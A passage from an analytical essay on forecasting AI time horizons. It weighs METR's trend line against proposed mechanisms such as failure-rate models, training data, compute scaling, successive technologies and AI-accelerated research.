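In *Space Longevity*, Gott reports a broader test on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993. The 95% formula had been right for 94.55% of them, with one case still undecided, so it was almost perfectly calibrated for the group. But a forecaster who knew which leaders were ill or facing an election could still have made better predictions than the formula for most of them, as Caves did with the oldest dogs. Repeated tests can show how far to trust a rule on average, but the rule may not give the best forecast for a case that people know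 something about.

### The line as a starting estimate

Many forecasters take a middle position, treating the trend line as a starting estimate and adjusting it for what they know. In the forum thread, the *AI 2027* authors listed their adjustments: a possible shift to a four-month doubling time, further acceleration, and help from AI systems that are not yet as good as the best human programmers. Alexander agrees that the best forecast comes from fully understanding the process, and offers Lindy's law for when that isn't possible. Caves advises people to use any timescale they can identify, even roughly, and expects that watching how something develops will usually help more than a carefully constructed prior.

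These adjustments can easily count the same cause twice. The slope already reflects the growth of every input over the period when the models METR measured came out, including whatever help coding assistants gave. A forecaster should therefore adjust only for a change in how fast an input is growing or how much it contributes. Companies were building more data centres throughout the period, so their continuing to do so is no reason to steepen the line. To adjust it, the forecaster would need a reason to expect construction to grow faster or slower than before.

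It is harder to determine how large the adjustment should be. Suppose that task length is doubling twice a year, so that it will take 1.9 years to grow from 12 hours to a month, and that a forecaster learns that the growth of one major input will halve. If that input produced all of the trend, task length will double once a year and the wait will be 3.8 years. If it produced half, the wait will be 2.5 years. Forecasters can't estimate the input's share from METR's trend line, because the main inputs all grew together over the years it covers.

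## Proposed mechanisms for the trend and what each predicts

A forecaster who knew what produces the trend in task length could work out how much each input contributes to it. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, some to explain why AI systems fail at long tasks and others to explain why these failures have become rarer.

### A constant rate of failure

The simplest account comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. It treats a task as a chain of steps, any of which can end the attempt. If an AI system has the same small chance of failing in each minute of human work, its success rate falls with task length in the way that a radioactive sample decays:

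P = e^(−λt)

P is the chance of success, t is the task length and λ is the failure rate per minute of human time. Setting P to one half gives the time horizon:

h = (log 2) / λ

The chance of success therefore halves with each additional horizon length. A system with a one-hour horizon completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. This explains why a system that can do a day's work is less likely to finish a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both days.

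The same equation gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon is log(1/0.8) divided by λ, so its ratio to the 50% horizon is log 0.8 / log 0.5, or 0.32. The 99% horizon is 1/69 as long as the 50% horizon. If both double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about three and a half years after the 50% horizon does.

Halving the failure rate doubles all of these horizons. That would explain why Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time at both success rates they studied, 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%.

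A constant failure rate predicts that a model's 80% horizon will be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, but the measured ratios are lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But the ratio is below 0.32 across models, ranging from 0.17 to 0.25. AI systems do worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant failure rate predicts.

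METR's human testers fit the model even less well. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that were around an hour and a half long, and on more than a fifth of those around 12 hours long. With a constant failure rate, their success rate at 12 hours would be 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the value for six hours.) Perhaps people are better at noticing and fixing their mistakes, but the testers also differed in skill, and mixing strong and weak testers also flattens the curve.

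By February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had given up the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

P = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets how long a task the system can manage, and k sets how the failure rate changes during the task. If k is 1, the rate is constant. If k is below 1, it falls, so a system that has completed the early steps is more likely to complete the later ones. Estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. METR's 80% horizons imply a k between 0.63 and 0.82, roughly the same as the estimate for AI models.

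The failure rate may be falling because systems have become better at recovering from errors. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed attempts and found that newer models were much better than GPT-4 at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action.

### Whether the failure rate really falls

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant failure rate look like a falling one. Suppose that an AI system has a horizon of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each half. It completes 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. Its failure rate seems to fall sharply after the first hour because by then it has failed nearly all of the hard tasks and only the easy ones are left. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

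Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that neither a Weibull curve nor METR's logistic curve can show how the failure rate changes during a task, however precisely the curve is measured. This is because many different mixtures of tasks produce the same curve, including mixtures in which the failure rate rises during every task.

Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. If a task has a constant failure rate, the chance of completing it in two separate attempts is:

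e^(−λt) · e^(−λt) = e^(−λ · 2t)

If every failure rate is constant, the chance of two successes at a task equals the chance of completing a task of the same kind that is twice as long. A plot of the chance of two successes should then look like the ordinary success curve shifted by exactly one doubling of task length. A larger shift means that failure rates fall during a task, and a smaller one means that they rise.

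Zhao applied this test to METR's records. The shift was significantly smaller than one doubling for all five most capable models in METR's original dataset. In the enlarged dataset, it was significantly smaller for nine of ten models, but for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed. The shift was not significantly larger than one doubling in any of the main analyses, so the repeated attempts provide no evidence of a falling failure rate.

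The test assumes that separate attempts are independent and that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. METR's data cannot confirm either assumption. A small shift could also mean that the difficulty of a task for AI grows faster than the time it takes people. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to build versions of the same task at several lengths and run each many times.

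This uncertainty matters most to people who need high reliability. According to Ord, the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's.

It matters much less for the trend. As models improved, k hardly changed and s grew, which lengthened the horizons at every success rate by the same factor. METR's line is straight because s grows exponentially, but no theory of how systems fail within a task explains why s grows this way. At 50% success, Ord's model gives the same dates as extrapolating METR's line alone. Its distinctive prediction is the ratio of 0.32, and the measurements already count against that prediction.

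### Training data

One answer that circulated on internet forums in 2026 is that failure rates fall because training data grows. On this view, a long task is a string of smaller challenges, and the failure rate is the share of those challenges that a system hasn't yet learned to handle. The more relevant examples it has seen in training, the smaller that share becomes. If the relationship is a power law, then:

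λ = c · D^(−a)

*D* is the amount of relevant training data, *c* is a constant, and *a* sets how quickly more data reduces failure. When *D* grows by a constant percentage each year, *λ* shrinks by a constant percentage, and the horizon grows exponentially. Like Wright's law for costs, the formula replaces the date with an input whose growth could speed up or slow down.

Suppose that relevant data has grown tenfold a year while the horizon has grown fourfold. The exponent a is then log 4 / log 10, or about 0.6. If data growth slowed to fourfold a year, the horizon would grow only 2.3-fold a year. Its doubling time would lengthen to ten months, whereas extrapolating the past trend would still predict six.

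Nobody has estimated the exponent, because nobody can count the relevant data. Developers once trained models mainly on text from the web, but now add large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check. A million similar coding exercises may teach a model less than a thousand varied ones. If "relevant" means whatever data turns out to help, no result could contradict the formula. The formula also omits the gains from letting a model reason for longer before it answers, which can raise its success rate without new training data.

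Comparing different kinds of work would be a better test. Developers can generate far more practice problems in coding and mathematics than in work whose results are hard to check. If data drives the trend, horizons should grow faster where practice data grows faster. METR found similar rates of growth across the domains it studied, although the horizons themselves differed greatly. That counts somewhat against the proposal, unless practice data was growing at similar rates in those domains.

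### Computing power

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses an input that is easier to count. Its model starts from the idea that a better algorithm is equivalent to more computing power. If A measures the quality of the algorithms and C is training compute, the horizon depends on their product. For small changes:

growth of h = ε · (growth of C + growth of A)

The number ε is the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute grows by 1% and the algorithms stay the same.

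The next step explains where better algorithms come from. Researchers find them by running experiments, which also takes compute, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If experimental compute, E, grows steadily, these two effects come into balance, and the algorithms improve at a fixed multiple r of the growth of E:

growth of A = r · growth of E

If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into one:

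growth of h = ε · (1 + r) · growth of compute

As long as ε and r stay the same, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. The paper infers that ε has been constant from the steady growth rates of both compute and horizons from 2019 to 2025.

The researchers then looked for separate evidence in two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used almost the same methods to train models of very different sizes. With the algorithms held fixed, horizon plotted against training compute should form a straight line on log scales, with the same slope for both families. The researchers gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level and fitted one shared slope to all 30 points. Compute accounted for about 91% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

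The points levelled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same body of text, which left the largest models with too little data for their size. When the researchers replaced actual compute with the smallest amount that could have produced an equally good model, R² rose to 0.949.

The fitted value of ε is 0.454, so ten times as much training compute would lengthen the horizon by a factor of 2.8, or one and a half doublings, if the algorithms stayed the same.

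A rough calculation can test whether this is enough to produce METR's trend. The paper cites estimates for OpenAI in which r is 0.95, researchers count for two-thirds of the input to algorithmic progress and compute for one-third, and staff grows 1.6-fold a year. If training and experimental compute also grow 4.5-fold a year, about the historical rate for training compute, the horizon doubles every 245 days, compared with the 207 days METR measured. None of the figures used in the calculation was fitted to METR's trend, so the agreement is some evidence for the mechanism.

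The test covers only two families, and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, using the method in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). When a benchmark reports only an overall score, the method assumes that success declines with task length about as steeply as it does on METR's own tasks. If the true decline is shallower, a given rise in score corresponds to a larger rise in the horizon, and ε is too low.

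More importantly, the test covers only the link between training compute and horizons. The forecast also depends on the claim that algorithmic progress slows when experimental compute does, and comparing models with the same algorithms can't test that. According to the paper, including human researchers makes little difference. With them included, and using the estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

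### When the compute runs short

To estimate the effect of a slowdown in compute growth, the paper uses OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending, as the press reported them in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly after that. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than on the trend line. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is further behind, so more of its growth falls in the slow period.

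The paper presents these dates mainly as an illustration, and 2033 now looks too late even if the mechanism is correct. At 207 days per doubling, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would grow to a month by about April 2028, before most of the projected slowdown, so the delay would affect longer horizons instead. The delay also depends on spending plans that OpenAI can revise. The researchers have published an online calculator that converts any path of compute into horizons.

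The delays are longer if ε is falling. A more flexible curve, in which each further increase in compute adds less, fits the Llama and Qwen results slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. With that curve, the slowdown delays the one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

The apparent acceleration since 2024 is harder to reconcile with the model. If the doubling time fell from 207 days to 89, horizon growth became 2.3 times as fast. The exponential growth rate of compute should then have risen by the same factor, which means going from 4.5-fold growth a year to about 33-fold. The paper's estimates of OpenAI's total research compute stay fairly close to a straight line on a log scale from 2018 to 2025, which makes a change of that size unlikely. The estimates are rough, because they are based on spending and on guesses about which chips OpenAI used. But if they are even approximately right,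 either METR's data exaggerate the acceleration or most of it came from something other than compute, such as the new training methods behind reasoning models.

### One technology after another

Ge and colleagues attribute the trend to a series of technologies, each of which improves rapidly and then levels off. In their general model, capability is the product of n sigmoids whose inflection points are a time a apart:

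f(x) = σ(x − a) · σ(x − 2a) · … · σ(x − na)

On a log scale, the product becomes a sum. The slope of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), so the slope of the whole curve is:

slope = [1 − σ(x − a)] + [1 − σ(x − 2a)] + … + [1 − σ(x − na)]

The slope can only fall if the set of technologies is fixed, because each bracket starts close to 1 and falls towards 0 as its technology matures. With four technologies whose inflection points are far apart, the slope starts at four and drops to three, two, one and then zero. Capability takes a third longer to double than at the start once the first technology levels off, twice as long after the second and four times as long after the third.

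A theorem by Ge and colleagues implies that the log of capability roughly follows a parabola that bends downwards between the first inflection point and the last. They write that staggered technologies sustain exponential growth, but exponential growth would make the log a straight line.

The model fitted to METR's data can bend upwards for a while. It multiplies the ability of the basic language model by one plus a term for reasoning. The reasoning term starts close to zero, then grows and steepens the curve, and finally levels off. A trend built from technologies that level off in this way can stay nearly straight only if new ones keep arriving.

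METR's time horizons doubled 14.4 times in the seven years from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6. If basic language models and reasoning had each contributed half of those doublings, each would have lengthened the horizon about 150-fold. To continue the trend, developers would need another technology with as large an effect every three and a half years.

The fit puts the inflection point for basic models at 21 November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The evidence for that date is thin because most of the record-setting models since then use reasoning, and it is hard to tell from their results how the underlying basic models would perform alone. Ge and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not tested the assumption that the two contributions multiply.

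Their forecast is similar to METR's until July 2026 and then levels off, unlike the extrapolated trend line. The general theory is harder to refute, because if growth continues, its defenders can always say that a new technology has arrived. To make it testable, they would have to name the technologies in advance and track each one separately. For example, they could measure the horizons of new AI models with reasoning switched off. If the fitted model is right, those horizons should already be levelling off, even while the record horizon keeps rising.

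### A horizon without limit

Other proposed mechanisms predict that task length will grow faster than exponentially. The simplest argument for this is based on where the trend would end rather than what causes it. A system that can do any task a human expert can would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches, so the doublings would have to speed up at some point before that system arrives.

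The argument is valid, but it assumes that such a system will exist and leaves open when the speed-up starts. METR's human testers also had a finite horizon by METR's own measure, since they succeeded only about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. An expert's horizon is infinite only if the comparison is always with someone who can finish the task.

Doublings could get faster, because a system that can plan a week of work, check its progress and correct its errors may need few new skills to work for two weeks. But long projects may require new abilities that METR's tasks don't test, such as working with other people.

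The AI Futures Project's model controls this with its "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", the parameter that, according to Kwa's note for METR, can move the automated programmer's arrival from 2028 to 2050. A simplified calculation shows how one parameter can have such a large effect. Suppose that each doubling takes q times as long as the one before. If the first takes T months, then n doublings take:

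T · (1 + q + q² + … + q^(n−1)) = T · (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

If q is less than 1, the doublings take less than T/(1 − q) in total, however many there are, so the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. The table assumes a 12-hour starting horizon and a four-month first doubling, and it includes the 125-year threshold from Moss's forecasts.

| Each doubling takes | Months to a one-month horizon | Months to a 125-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
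|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 13 | 31 | 40 |
| 5% less | 14 | 42 | 80 |
| The same time | 15 | 57 | Never |
| 5% more | 16 | 81 | Never |
| 10% more | 18 | 117 | Never |

The date of the one-month horizon hardly depends on q, but the 125-year horizon takes between two and a half and almost ten years to reach, depending on q. Measurements of the next few doublings will therefore do little to narrow the range of later dates.

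### AI that speeds up AI research

Feedback could explain the upward bend, since AI systems already help with AI research and better systems may help more. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks when this process could keep accelerating even if a company added no chips or staff.

In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks that all have to get done. Capability is the share of them that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on that share. Both have to improve quickly. The tasks left to people limit the pace of research however efficient AI becomes at the rest, and if AI takes on new kinds of work without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

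Ideas also get harder to find, so progress has to outpace the rising difficulty. Tadepalli measures whether it does with a rate of return. For efficiency, this is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If it is above one, each round of research improves efficiency by more than enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next. For capability, the return is the number of times the same doubling of effort doubles the limit set by the remaining human tasks. The acceleration sustains itself only if both returns are above one.

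| Condition | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure reflects the ranges chosen for six uncertain inputs and is not the probability of such an acceleration. Lowering the central estimate for efficiency by about 6% would take it below the threshold and end the explosion in the model. The published estimates behind that central estimate differ more than tenfold. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold.

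The capability estimate depends on METR's trend. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, and calculates how much more of the work AI can do each time the horizon doubles. In the central case, a doubling automates 60% of the work that remained for people. That figure depends on how research hours are divided between short and long tasks, which Tadepalli estimated from 15 of METR's tasks, all longer than four hours. Using all 27 tasks longer than one hour reduces the figure to 30%.

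The calculation gives a condition under which METR's line should steepen, but it can't explain why the line has been straight, because it takes the growth of the horizon as an input.

The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which is central to the account in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. If researchers, human or artificial, spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, adding more researchers helps little. Tadepalli cites a study that estimated that researchers and compute were good substitutes when it counted all research compute, but not substitutes at all when it counted the compute needed for experiments at the scale of the largest models.

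METR found that capabilities at Anthropic recently advanced about twice as fast as before. Feedback would produce such an acceleration, but the finding is weak evidence that the acceleration can sustain itself. The leading AI companies have more than doubled their staff each year since late 2022, and their compute has grown even faster. A company that keeps adding both can speed up for a time even if the returns to research are below one.

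### What a slowdown would reveal

The clearest test would be a period of slower compute growth, because the accounts differ over how much progress would continue without that growth. Tadepalli attributes 46% (range 31% to 71%) of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to training compute. The estimate comes from the same work on Llama and Qwen, which implies that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year while training compute grew about 4.5-fold. Two other ways of dividing the growth give 40% and 52%.

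Suppose that the horizon is doubling every 207 days when the growth of compute halves.

| Account | New doubling time | Doublings in the first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Bare trend line | 207 days | 3.5 |
| Better software supplies 46% of the growth and continues as before | 284 days | 2.6 |
| Algorithms depend on experimental compute and human staff | About 375 days | 1.9 |
| Algorithms depend on experimental compute alone | 414 days | 1.8 |

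If AI research can sustain its own acceleration, the doubling time in the second row would start to shrink again even if compute growth didn't recover. In the last two rows, the doubling time would stay long until compute growth recovered.

After one year, the bare line and the last row would differ by less than one doubling, which is within the error of METR's recent estimates for a single model. After two years they would differ by 1.8 doublings, which METR could probably detect if it had long enough tasks. The last two rows would still be almost impossible to tell apart. Researchers would also need the companies' figures for training and experimental compute, because companies that cut spending on chips might also cut hiring and data collection, and a slower trend would again have several possible causes.
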